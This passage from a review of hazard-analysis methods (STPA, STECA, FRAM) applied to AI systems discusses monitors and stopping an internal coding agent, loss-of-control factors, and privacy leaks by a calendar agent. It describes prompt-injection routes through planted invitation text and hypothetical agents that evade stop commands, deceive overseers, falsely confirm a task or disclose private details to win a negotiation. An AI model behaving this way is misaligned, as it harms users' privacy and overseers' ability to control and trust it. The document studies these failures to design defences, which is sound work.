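The team should consider each entry under normal use, during an attack, and when a trusted person has turned hostile. The third case would have mattered most for the cockpit door. Kolb and colleagues say that STPA-SafeSec may reveal conflicts, but that system-theoretic methods are not designed to record them. The team therefore also needs a table like this one.

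Software can help check for such conflicts. When Kolb and colleagues modelled the door in Alloy, a tool that searches for situations that violate a set of rules, they found that a rule guaranteeing escape from a fire also let burglars in. Doshi and colleagues used Alloy to check that their restrictions prevented data leaks and still let an agent do its job. Such a tool can find contradictions between written rules, but it can't supply a missing rule.

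Someone must then decide which constraint to relax. Bieder and Pettersen Gould point out in *Exploring the Interrelations Between Safety and Security* that these trade-offs involve power relations inside and outside an organisation. The payment agent's suppliers, for example, bear much of the cost of late payment but have no say in the firm's safeguards.

Three of the four measures in the table make it harder to pay bills on time. Each delay may be acceptable alone, but together they could leave the agent with more unpaid bills as five o'clock approaches. That deadline was one reason the agent falsely confirmed a call, so the firm should also tell it that a late payment is better than a false record.

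## What STPA has found when applied to AI systems

The payment agent is an invented case with known flaws, so it cannot show whether STPA would find flaws that nobody had noticed. Published analyses of AI systems are better evidence, although most also use simplified or hypothetical systems. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) was an early attempt to apply STPA to AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied it to an AI coding agent and found causes of loss that an unstructured review might miss.

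### Reading an AI company's published rules

The broadest analysis so far, by Carlucci and colleagues, covers an AI developer whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. The agent can change the company's own software, possibly including the programs that train and monitor later models. The researchers had no access to a real company's internal records, so they modelled a generic developer from public documents. These included the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and laws such as California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents.

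One of their three methods was Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a relative of STPA for systems that exist only as a description. Analysts take a document about how people intend to run a system. They check whether every control loop has all its parts, whether someone is responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers coordinate. No AI developer publishes such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from their sources and turned it into a control structure with 21 rows. Where the sources did not supply an entry, they wrote "absent" instead of guessing. Six of the rows look roughly like this:

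| Action | Who does it | Feedback they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Review code changes before they enter the shared codebase | A human reviewer | The change, with an AI reviewer's comments |
| Maintain the policy on which sensitive resources the model can reach | Absent | Absent |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and summarise it every quarter | Absent | Absent |
| Pause or restrict a model if confidence in it drops | Absent | Absent |
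| Report incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent | Absent | The incident itself |
| Allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit | The executive safety officer | Absent |

The analysis found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Many of the gaps and inconsistencies in day-to-day safeguards concern speed and capacity. For example, a person may not see a flagged session until about 30 minutes after it ends. In that time, an agent that acts every ten seconds could take another 180 actions.

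At higher levels, the problem is more often that nobody is named, as with the four actions that have no one in the second column. Four safeguards are also enforced but have no named author for their rules: access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated security tests, and sandboxes (restricted environments in which the agent runs). This matters because reviewers look at one code change at a time, so ten small exceptions could each pass review and together give the agent far more freedom than anyone intended.

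Carlucci and colleagues also report that a named officer can widen deployment, by allowing it before an audit, while no named counterpart can narrow it. However, in another row of their table, the same officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The gap seems to be narrower than they report, in that the sources do not name anyone who can withdraw a model already in use.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have arrangements it hasn't published. Their version of STECA has a second pass that compares the published arrangements with outside evidence, such as whistleblowers' accounts, but all the findings above come from the first pass. The findings are still useful to a regulator, because some of the duties with nobody named to carry them out are required by law. It is less clear how much STECA contributed, since an auditor who read the same documents asking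 "who does this, and how would they know if it went wrong?" might have found many of the same gaps.

### Stopping an agent too late

For the STPA itself, Carlucci and colleagues used a much simpler control structure with three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the AI agent. The agent is in the middle of the diagram, taking instructions from the engineer and issuing its own commands when it writes code or runs a program.

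In one unsafe control action, the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced something harmful. This can happen without anything breaking, for example because the alert waited in a queue or the team needed approval before acting. Suppose the alert takes 20 minutes to arrive, approval takes 15 and the stop command takes one second. Making the stop command more reliable would not shorten the 35-minute delay before it is sent.

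A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios from the unsafe control actions, and another copy of it grouped them into 35 types. In some scenarios, an engineer stops checking the agent's work because it has been right so far, or an employee knows that the agent should be stopped but expects to suffer for stopping it. In others, the agent puts finishing its task ahead of a stop command or finds a way around a restriction. The invented payment agent behaved similarly when it ticked a box to meet a deadline.

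Some of the links in the analysis are hard to follow. For instance, Carlucci and colleagues list "stops the agent when it is operating normally" as an unsafe control action and connect it to two hazards: safeguards that do not match the model's capabilities, and a task beyond what the company has validated the model for. Stopping such an agent doesn't obviously cause either. It could do harm by interrupting important work, but none of their eight hazards quite describes that.

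Carlucci and colleagues also chose a narrow set of losses. All six are losses to the developer, such as stolen intellectual property, lost revenue or lost control of its own software. They treat deaths and other harm to the public as losses in a larger system, because including them would blur the boundary of the analysis. This keeps the work manageable but leaves out any harm that falls entirely on outsiders.

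### Safeguards that wear away

The third method was the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how systems can fail even when every control exists and works. Analysts divide the work into activities and record what each one needs, produces and depends on. They then ask what happens if several activities vary at once, each within its normal range.

Carlucci and colleagues used six activities, including writing code with the agent, reviewing it, monitoring the agent and setting the company's policies. They found four ways in which ordinary work could weaken control:

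- Several safeguards become looser together, because the same pressures act on all of them. Staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, and review more code in the same number of hours.
- The company installs a new model overnight, but the monitoring is still tuned to the old one.
- The agent writes more and more of the code, tests and documentation that people later use to judge whether its work is normal.
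- The agent attaches an explanation to each change, and the reviewer checks whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging it afresh.

The first of these is dangerous because increases in miss rates multiply across checks. Suppose a harmful change has to get past three independent checks, each of which misses 10% of such changes, so that one in 1,000 gets through. If growing trust in the agent raises each miss rate to 20%, no single check looks disastrous, but eight in 1,000 get through. A company that audits its checks separately could easily overlook the combined effect.

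STECA and STPA can reveal that a safeguard has no owner or acts too slowly. To follow the safeguard over time, analysts can use FRAM to choose what to measure once it is running, such as the number of exceptions or the delay between an alert and a response. Carlucci and colleagues want companies to publish summaries of these figures but give the details only to a confidential auditor, since an attacker could use them too.

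This use of FRAM has two serious limits. Analysts are supposed to watch people work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how the work is meant to happen. FRAM also assumes that everyone involved is doing their best under imperfect conditions, which would be false if an agent deliberately evaded its monitors or an employee helped it do so. To their credit, Carlucci and colleagues report two patterns that they dropped, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was an ordinary software quality problem.

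### Causes of losing control

A team that analyses an AI system has to think of the causes itself, and engineers used to brakes and valves may not know what to look for. To help, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) drew up a table of prompts in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They took the simplest possible control loop, in which people oversee a system that contains an AI model, and considered how the model could cause trouble in each part of the loop.

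Many of the prompts concern the overseers' process model. Suppose overseers believe that developers trained a model to do X, but the training rewarded something slightly different, X′. If X and X′ call for the same behaviour in every test, nobody will notice until the model is in a situation where they differ. Overseers can also underestimate a model and give it weak safeguards, or overestimate it and rely on it for work it cannot do.

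Other prompts concern the overseers' decisions. The overseers may see that they should switch a system off but depend on it too much to do so. They may also relax a rule because there have been no accidents, when they have only been lucky.

Barrett and colleagues include the possibility that a model disobeys because it understands the safety goal better than its overseers do. Pilots may refuse an instruction from air traffic control for the same reason. The difference is presumably that a pilot can explain the refusal to people with good reason to trust pilots, whereas overseers may be unable to tell a model's wise refusal from a dangerous one.

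They tried the table on a hypothetical AI agent that reads suspects' chat messages for an intelligence agency and flags bomb plots. Human overseers check samples of the flagged and unflagged messages. The prompts led to scenarios such as overseers miscalculating the agent's error rate, or adding a keyword that unexpectedly changes how the agent judges everything else. Sampling is also likely to miss plots when they are rare. If two of a million unflagged conversations conceal a plot, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 2% chance of including either.

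Barrett and colleagues found the table straightforward to use, but they had written it themselves and did not compare it with another method. They also excluded malicious people from the analysis, treating the plotters only as something for the agent to detect. This is a striking omission because the system exists to catch plotters, who would have a strong incentive to learn which phrases it flags and avoid them.

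### A controller nobody can read

STPA analysts normally study how a controller makes decisions. This is difficult when the controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), because even its designers cannot easily explain its decisions. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method by replacing the control structure with the stages of a task and looking for causes by experiment.

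Their example is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They divided its flight into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and then applied the four types of unsafe control action to each stage. The drone might fail to avoid a tree, swerve when there is no tree, turn too late or turn too little. To find out when these things happen, they flew it around a tree in increasingly strong wind:

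| Wind speed (metres per second) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The drone's main problem was turning with the wrong strength. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that it was safe to use in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second, provided the obstacles resembled those in training.

That conclusion is too generous. Senczyszyn and colleagues report 20 flights for the conditions they describe in detail, so a 95% success rate means one failure. With so few flights, the true failure rate at that wind speed could plausibly be as high as one in four. The drone also came closer to the tree than the permitted 25 centimetres even when there was no wind. The researchers counted those flights as successes because the drone hit nothing, although they had listed flying too close as a hazard. STPA is meant to catch cases like this, where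 a hazard occurs without causing a loss.

They then planned extra training in strong wind and a larger penalty for flying close to obstacles, but have not yet reported whether this helped. The approach also gives up one of STPA's strengths, because without a control structure the analysis leaves out the operator who might send the drone out in a storm and the manager who might tell the operator to. It also leaves out attackers. The proposed disturbances, such as wind, fog and noisy sensors, are not timed for when the drone is most vulnerable, as an attack could be.

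### Language models as analysts

STPA takes a lot of work, and several groups have tried to hand some of it to language models. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, explain the problem with a system that has 20 control actions. Each can be unsafe in four ways, and each of those can have four types of loss scenario, so the team may have to write 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. (They call this growth exponential, but it is 16 scenarios per command however large the system gets.)

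Early results were poor. According to Raeisdanaei and colleagues, fewer than half of a model's suggestions were correct in one evaluation, and about half in another. Their own tool gives a newer model the whole control diagram and prompts it for many suggestions at once, which an engineer then accepts or rejects. They claim high accuracy, but their test case came from the STPA handbook, which has been public since 2018, so the model may have seen the answers in training.

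An AI tool that carries out safety analyses can also be unsafe. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built such a tool and then applied STPA to it. Their controllers include the language model, the program that checks its output, and the engineer who can override that check. The unsafe control actions they found include these:

- The tool fails to log a question it puts to the model, so nobody can later trace where a result came from.
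- Someone emails a report while it still contains unresolved errors.
- The model or its instructions change between two runs, and nobody records the change.
- Someone tampers with the description of the system under analysis, and the altered text steers the result.

The first three can easily be accidents, while the last is an attack, for instance by prompt injection. This is the clearest case among these studies of one analysis finding both accidents and attacks. The question "when could this command be unsafe?" led to both, without a separate security method.

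Tetteh and colleagues turned the hazards into eight rules for the tool and tested whether language models analysing the tool would arrive at the same rules. A pair of strong models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, covered all eight, while a weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, covered three. The strong pair also covered all eight for a separate code-review tool whose description did not mention prompt injection.

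These scores are less impressive than they look because the models' prompts already contained the eight rules, including an instruction to look for tampered descriptions. In a better test, without the rules, the weaker pair covered 4.7 of the eight on average over three repeats, more than with them. Models therefore seem able to find many of these problems unaided, but the perfect score doesn't show that they can find all of them.

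Four models given the same description of the tool produced between 48 and 248 unsafe control actions, a result that may matter more for STPA as a whole than the previous one. The program creates four entries for every command, so the models' control structures must have ranged from 12 commands to 62. Each analysis was complete for the control structure its model had drawn. If an attacker's edits to the description led a model to leave a controller out of the control structure, the program would create no entries for that controller, and the report would still look complete.

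### How far to trust these findings

The studies differ most in which people they consider and what those people might do:

| Study | Human mistakes | Deliberate human action | The AI system's own behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlucci and colleagues | Yes | Barely; they assume security controls against intruders and insiders, but put no attacker in the STPA | Yes, including attempts to avoid being stopped |
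| Barrett and colleagues | Yes | Excluded | Yes, including deception |
| Senczyszyn and colleagues | No | No | Yes, but only errors of skill |
| Tetteh and colleagues | Yes | Yes, through a tampered description | Yes, such as citing standards that do not exist |

Only Tetteh and colleagues clearly include all three contributions to a mixed pathway, but they list them as separate hazards and do not connect them. The three fit easily into one scenario, in which a supplier alters the description of its product so that the model plays down a hazard, the model cites an invented standard in support, and a busy engineer overrides the warning about the standard and sends out the report.

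Each of these studies was a demonstration by people who had proposed or adapted the method. Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that any of the hazards they identified occur in practice. Tetteh and colleagues did not have safety engineers independently assess their tool's output, and the other two studies used a simulation and a hypothetical agency. It is reasonable to conclude that STPA can be applied to AI systems and that it directs attention to people and procedures that a test of the model alone would leave out. It is still unknown whether STPA finds the most important problems.

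The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts with the same documents would draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which are meant to make judgements visible so that others can challenge them. That defence is reasonable when a team uses STPA to improve its own design. It is weaker if a regulator accepts an analysis as proof that a company has searched the whole system for hazards, because the company could draw a small control structure and truthfully report that it had examined every command in it.

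Real incidents could provide a stricter test. In the four cases described earlier in which Claude strayed onto real systems, a partner's security tests had internet access by mistake. The documents that Carlucci and colleagues used identify misconfigured sandboxes as a danger. But the researchers drew the boundary of their system around the developer, so an outside partner who builds its tests would not appear in the diagram. Analysts who drew a wider boundary might have included the partner, and would then have had to ask how the developer could know that a test was cut off from the internet.

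## A mixed pathway analysed step by step in a calendar agent

Tetteh and colleagues found accidents, attacks and AI errors in one analysis but did not connect them in a single scenario. Doshi and colleagues give the example of a calendar agent with only three tools, which is simple enough to show how accidents, attacks and AI errors connect.

### The leaked appointment

The agent resolves scheduling conflicts after the user edits her calendar. It can list her events with their details, update an event and send an email. Doshi and colleagues give this job to a language model because a conflict often has several possible solutions, and the agent may need to negotiate with people by email.

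In their example, the user adds "STD treatment appointment" (for a sexually transmitted disease) to her calendar at noon the next day. The agent tells her that she already has a meeting with Bob then and asks whether to move the meeting to 3 pm. She agrees. The agent moves the meeting and emails her colleagues about the change, but the email reveals the appointment.

Nobody attacked the system, and all three tools worked. The user approved the change, but the agent had asked her only about the meeting time, not about what it would write to her colleagues.

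### Losses, hazard and control structure

Doshi and colleagues adapt the early steps of STPA. They list the people affected and what each of them values, then turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of her private information. The other people at the meeting value timely communication, so another loss is hearing about a change too late.

These losses lead to two requirements. Notification emails must contain only essential details of the event, with no personal reasons unless the user has explicitly authorised them. The agent must promptly notify every attendee when it changes an event. The second requirement makes the first harder to meet, because every change produces an email that could leak private details.

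Doshi and colleagues do not draw a control structure, but their example contains enough detail for a small one:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| User | Gives the agent instructions and approves or rejects its proposals | The agent's questions and reports |
| Agent | Updates events and sends emails | The list of events, and replies from attendees |

Attendees have no authority over the agent, but their invitations and replies reach it as text. The two controllers, the user and the agent, also have different process models. The user believes Bob will hear only about the new time. The agent has the appointment's title but may have no information about who is allowed to know it.

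The hazard is that private information is accessible to someone not entitled to it. An analysis would find several unsafe control actions, such as moving the wrong meeting or notifying nobody. The one analysed here is that the agent emails private information to someone not entitled to it.

### Five routes to the same email

Doshi and colleagues mention both mistakes and attacks as possible causes, but the leak they describe in detail is accidental. The other routes below, including the mixed route, extend their example.

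The accidental leak is a model slip. The agent mentions the appointment because people often explain why they are moving a meeting. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) gave 15 agents everyday tasks in a workspace that also contained information the recipient should not see. Twelve agents leaked some of it in more than half of the scenarios. The scenarios came from a search that favoured leaks, so ordinary users would probably see lower rates. The differences between agents are more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98%, although both completed most of their tasks.

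The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested a similar scheduling task. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes an agent that has to arrange a meeting with another company and summarise the previous one. Its notes also mention that its employer is considering suing that company. In Singapore's runs of this and five other scenarios, one of the three agents met every safety criterion in all 60 runs but did everything correctly in only 58% of them. An agent can therefore avoid slips, but it may still do the job badly.

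An attacker can also plant text by sending the user an invitation whose description tells any AI assistant to include the user's other events in its reply. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers a defence in which the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads any untrusted text. The invitation then cannot make the agent send an extra email, but it can still change the contents of an email already in the plan. The calendar agent has to email attendees after every change, so the attacker doesn't need an extra email.

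The user can also cause the leak with a careless instruction. She might write "tell people why I'm moving things, so they don't think I'm avoiding them", having forgotten about the clinic. In one of Goel and Gurevych's runs, a user asked the agent to send Nora the remaining items on a to-do list. The agent sent all 12, including items about a vet and a plumber that didn't concern her.

A malicious user could cause the leak deliberately. Suppose the calendar's owner lets a deputy manage it, and the deputy wants to embarrass her. He tells the agent to move the meeting and explain why, then approves the email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a milder example, in which someone asks a booking agent for a friend's schedule, supposedly to plan a surprise party.

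Finally, the agent may disclose the reason because that settles the conflict faster. Suppose Bob replies that 3 pm is inconvenient. The agent could suggest other times, but Bob will probably agree at once if he hears that the reason is medical. Nobody could tell from the email alone whether the agent disclosed the reason to persuade Bob or by mistake. Testers could run the task many times with a simulated Bob who accepts the new time and many times with one who objects. If the agent gives the reason much more often when Bob objects, it is probably using the reason to persuade him.

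### A route that needs three contributions

Now suppose that the developer has trained the agent to keep personal reasons private unless two conditions hold: the user has left the matter to the agent, and the recipient needs to know. This agent would avoid most of the leaks above. It can still leak the appointment in the following way:

1. The user tells the agent to sort out the week's conflicts and "give people whatever they need".
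2. A nosy colleague sends her an invitation for noon. The description includes an invented rule that the meeting can move only for medical reasons, which the attendee must state.
3. The agent could leave the conflict for the user to settle. It instead gives the colleague the reason, because that resolves the conflict.

Each contribution was necessary. Without the loose instruction, the agent would have asked the user first. Without the invented rule, "she has another appointment" would have been enough. If the agent had left the conflict open, the user could have declined the invitation without explaining.

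The colleague doesn't need to know that she has a medical appointment. He can send invitations for several different times and read the replies. The planted text contains no obvious command to ignore previous instructions, so software that looks for such commands may treat it as an ordinary booking rule.

As with the payment agent, separate tests could miss this route. Suppose testers run the agent 200 times under each of four conditions and get these invented results:

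| | No planted rule | Planted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction | 0 leaks | 0 leaks |
| Loose instruction | 0 leaks | 90 leaks |

Only a test that combines a loose instruction with a planted rule reveals the leak, which then occurs in 45% of runs.

### Information flow control

Doshi and colleagues want guarantees that don't depend on the model behaving well. Their main tool is information flow control, which attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the label before the data can go anywhere.

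In a simple version, the label is the set of people who may read the data. The details of the meeting have the label {user, Bob}, and the appointment has the label {user}. Text that draws on both may go only to people who appear in both sets:

*{user, Bob} ∩ {user} = {user}*

Bob is not in the resulting set, so the system blocks the email. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) includes the same rule, which lets a tool send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The check runs outside the model, so it works the same way whatever led the agent to write the email.

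Labels can also record how far data can be trusted. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give each piece of data a confidentiality level *C* and an integrity level *I*. Data derived from several sources gets the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them. With simple ranked levels, data may flow to a destination only if

*C(data) ≤ C(destination)* and *I(data) ≥ I(destination)*

The first condition stops private data from reaching Bob. The second stops a stranger's invitation from determining whom the agent emails.

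A language model combines everything it reads. Once the agent has listed the user's events, anything it writes might draw on the appointment, so a cautious system labels all of it {user}. Bob then can't receive even the new time of his own meeting. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, call this spread of restrictive labels "label creep". They simulated systems of several agents and found that giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the spread but did not prevent it. Some spread was inevitable because their simulation had no way to lower a label.

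The usual remedy is declassification, a controlled exception that releases specified information. For the calendar agent, the system could reveal that the user is busy from noon to one but withhold the reason. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several people, includes a similar scheduling task in which colleagues can learn that someone is unavailable on Monday from 9 to 10, but not the medical or legal reason. Availability alone still reveals something. *CalBench* (2026) counts disclosing it as a privacy leak, and someone who is busy at the same hour every week for two months may well be having treatment.

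One workable design combines two measures that Doshi and colleagues suggest. Ordinary software masks the details of unrelated private events before they reach the model, and the agent notifies attendees with a fixed template containing the meeting's name and its old and new times. The agent can't leak a reason it never received, but it also can't tell a medical appointment from a haircut, so it may move the wrong event. It can no longer negotiate freely with Bob either, and that flexibility was the reason for using a language model.

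Girrens and Wang found a similar drawback. Their agent writes a complete plan before it reads any untrusted data. When they added the label checks, successful attacks fell from 0.4% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53% to 29%. Attacks rarely succeeded even without the checks, so the checks added little protection in this test. Most of the rejected plans used untrusted data in a sensitive action. A rule against this would stop the calendar agent from acting on a reply from Bob that 4 pm would suit him better.

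### Controls against each route

Doshi and colleagues sort their rules into four tiers. A blocklist forbids certain flows, such as private data going into an email. A "mustlist" requires certain actions, such as emailing each attendee after a change. An allowlist lets the agent take safe actions without asking the user, and a confirmation tier sends uncertain cases to the user. Other developers also filter outgoing emails with a second model or a list of keywords.

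The table applies four of these controls to the six routes. It assumes that the labels are correct.

| Route | Blocking the data flow | Approval prompt | Filter on outgoing emails | Required follow-up emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model slip | Works | Works if the user reads the full email | May work | No protection |
| Planted text | Works | May miss hidden characters | May miss disguised data | No protection |
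| Careless instruction | Works | Gives the user a second chance | May work | No protection |
| Malicious deputy | Works if he cannot grant exceptions | Fails, because he is the approver | May work, but he can reword the email | No protection |
| Agent's own choice | Works | Works if the user reads the full email | May miss a hint | No protection |
| Mixed route | Works | Works if the user notices the disclosure | May work | No protection |

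Required follow-up emails protect attendees from missing a change but do not prevent a leak, so the agent also needs a control on what the emails contain.

Blocking the data flow is the only control that works on every route, but Doshi and colleagues allow the user to approve exceptions. That makes sense when the user is the person the information is about, but a deputy who is logged in can approve the exception himself. The system should therefore require approval from the calendar's owner, on a device the deputy does not control. He could still read the calendar and phone Bob, but he could no longer use the agent to send the news from her account.

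Approval prompts are unreliable even when the approver is honest. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests from an agent. In one scenario, the user has allowed the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asks to send a file called report.csv. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, but the agent built the file from raw invoice data several steps earlier.

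Participants who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the user's original restriction and a full log of events approved 32.5%. An interface that also connected the earlier steps to the pending action lowered this to 24.2%, although the difference between the last two results could be due to chance. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, so participants were probably more suspicious than people would be at work.

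Some users switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. For the calendar agent, a useful prompt would show the exact email, its recipients and the private event it draws on.

Filters have a different weakness, which is that they can remove information the recipient needs. When Goel and Gurevych had a separate model remove inappropriate content from three agents' messages, the share of scenarios with a leak fell from 38% to 10%. But the share of messages containing everything the recipient needed also fell, from 63% to 23%, because the filter had no information about the task.

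In the same tests, instructing the agent to first name the recipient and consider what was appropriate for that person cut leaks from 52% to 16% of the runs it did not refuse. More messages also contained what the recipient needed. This defence against accidental leaks is easy to add, but the tests had no attacker, so they don't show whether it would also work against planted text.

### What the Alloy check proves

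Doshi and colleagues tested their rules on a formal model written in Alloy. The model describes the three tools, the steps an agent can take and the labelled messages that pass between them. It also defines a leak as private data reaching a tool that isn't authorised to receive it.

Alloy's analyser then examines every possible sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an external email. With the rules, it found none. It still found safe sequences in which the agent creates an event, reschedules it and emails the participants, so the rules do not prevent leaks simply by blocking every action.

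This is stronger evidence than a set of test runs, because the analyser covers every sequence within its limit, including those a model would rarely produce. With three tools, there are 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 possible sequences of six calls, even ignoring differences in what each call contains. But if the analyst sets the limit at six steps, the result does not cover a leak that takes seven. Most design errors show up in short examples, so this is often an acceptable risk.

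The Alloy model assumes that user confirmation can make a flow acceptable, so a sequence in which the malicious deputy approves the email counts as safe. The check therefore rules out only leaks of private data that happen without the required approval.

The result also applies only to the formal model of the agent. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that would intercept real tool calls. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, warns that formal models of agents may be inaccurate and that the written rules may not capture what people meant.

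An Alloy check could also catch a contradiction between two of Doshi and colleagues' suggestions. One, offered as a cautious option, forbids the agent to send emails once it has listed the events. The other requires it to email every attendee after a change. Since the agent needs the list to find a conflict, it could not move a meeting without breaking one of these rules.

### What remains uncovered

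All these guarantees depend on correct labels. If someone enters the appointment as "Lunch with Dr K" and the system labels it public, the block will let it through. Doshi and colleagues propose that each tool should label its own data, with an "unsure" label that triggers a question to the user. They expect this to work for a company's own tools but say tools from an open market would need a further check, such as certification.

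A language model could assign the labels instead. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model labels documents once and fixed software then uses the labels to decide who may read them. This is cheaper than employing people to label them, but one wrong label can cause many wrong decisions. All 24 agents in the experiment requested one of the documents, so a wrong label on it could have produced 24 wrong decisions.

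Permitted actions can also cause harm. The rule about private data in Doshi and colleagues' example applies to emails, but the agent could instead write "moved because of clinic visit" in the meeting description, where Bob can read it. Baek and colleagues test for this kind of leak in a scenario where an agent adds a flight to a calendar others can see. An analyst could close the gap by also applying the rule to updates of shared events.

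Some permitted actions cause harm without revealing anything private. Suppose a colleague wants to keep an opponent out of a budget meeting. He sends the user an urgent invitation for the same time, knowing that the opponent can't attend in the next free slot. The agent moves the budget meeting to that slot and correctly notifies everyone. No rule about privacy or notification would stop this, because the harm comes from the new time. The analysts would have to add "someone manipulates who can attend" to the losses and look for new constraints.

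The most serious limit is the number of tools. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one job because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that can do anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. An agent that can write and run code could put the appointment in a web address, a file name or an image, and no analyst could list every action of this kind in advance.

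A firm can still restrict the data a general-purpose agent receives and the networks it can reach. This protects the appointment even from actions nobody has thought of, but it also prevents the agent from doing any work that needs the blocked data or connections.

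## Whether hazard analysis can leave intent out

The most dependable control on the calendar agent is a check that stops private data from reaching the wrong person, and it works the same way whatever the cause of the leak. If most good controls are like that, analysts can design them without working out why anyone acts as they do. Young and Leveson make roughly this case for STPA-Sec. They want security analysts to focus less on the threat that triggers a loss and more on the system that let the threat succeed.

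### The argument and its main example

The argument has three premises:

1. The loss is the same whatever the motive. An exploding chemical plant does the same damage whether someone opened a valve by mistake or on purpose.
2. A loss requires a hazardous state, and the designers control that state. They don't control who wants to attack the system.
3. The best controls against accidents are also the best controls against attacks.

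If these are true, intent only adds loss scenarios, and analysts can leave it until the last step.

Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, is the main example. A mechanical limiter would have prevented the damage whether the false speed reading came from a broken sensor or a saboteur. An analogue gauge would also have shown the operators the speed without relying on the software. Similarly, in friendly fire, a crew shoots at a friendly aircraft because they believe it is hostile, whether a signal failed or the enemy tricked them.

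Leaving intent until late is also practical, because defenders often don't know it and may never find out. If they design their barriers for the wrong attacker, even an unskilled attacker may get through.

Young and Leveson regard an adversary's actions as critical, but want analysts to understand the system before considering them. Their claim is therefore mainly about when analysts should consider intent. Leveson has since taken a stronger position, calling the difference between deliberate and accidental causes irrelevant to safety engineering when the consequences are the same.

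The stronger claim is easier to test if we separate a saboteur's motive, which is the reason he wants to break the centrifuges, from his adaptation, which is what he does when his first method fails. The argument works much better for motive than for adaptation.

### Is the loss the same?

Motive seems to affect the loss when information leaks. If a hospital emails a list of patients to the wrong clinic, the clinic will probably delete it, but if a blackmailer steals the same list, the patients may suffer for years.

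A defender of the argument can reply that STPA assumes the worst case, here that a blackmailer gets the list, so the hospital should try equally hard to prevent both leaks. This is a good answer for prevention, but it is less convincing after a leak, because a hospital that treated every misdirected email as blackmail would frighten its patients needlessly.

People may also object to losing control of an AI system even if it does no damage. Barrett and colleagues mention a view that losing control is a harm in itself, though it is more commonly seen as a hazardous state that may lead to harm. Neither view requires the system to have a motive, since people who cannot stop a system have lost control of it whatever it is trying to do.

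### Do designers control the hazard?

Designers control the hazardous state only while their controls work, and an attacker can interfere with those controls or adapt to them. If the plant limits the top speed of its centrifuges, a saboteur might try to wear them out by repeatedly speeding them up and slowing them down within the permitted range.

The reply is that worst-case conditions already allow for adaptation. Analysts assume that the speed will vary in the most damaging way, without asking how likely this is, and look for a constraint that prevents the damage. "The centrifuge must not exceed its maximum speed" was too narrow, but "The centrifuge must not run in a way that damages it" would also cover the repeated changes in speed.

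This reply works only up to a point. Worst-case conditions in STPA are conditions outside the system, such as the wind around a nuclear plant, whereas an intruder in the control network changes conditions inside it. Analysts can apply the worst-case rule to conditions inside the system too, but if they assume that an attacker controls every sensor, controller and safeguard, no design is safe.

Analysts have to limit the attacks they consider, perhaps by assuming that an intruder can falsify anything sent over the network but cannot touch the machines. They need to revisit such assumptions about what attackers can do as attackers improve, but they still don't need to know why anyone would attack.

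### Are the best controls the same?

A mechanical limiter works against any attacker who can't reach it, but other controls against accidents may fail against an attacker. An engineer concerned only with faults might reasonably add a second speed sensor instead of a limiter. But as with the aircraft's instruments, an attacker who can reach both sensors can make them agree on a false speed.

Young and Leveson could fairly answer that a speed limiter protects centrifuges better than a second sensor, but many systems have no control that simple. For example, a firm can cap each payment at $1,000 to limit the cost of a typing error, but a thief can get round the cap by making 50 payments of $999. A daily cap would stop this and also limit the damage from a program that accidentally sent the same payment 50 times.

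The premise may be right that the best control is the same for accidents and attacks, but analysts may not recognise it until they imagine someone trying to get round the obvious control.

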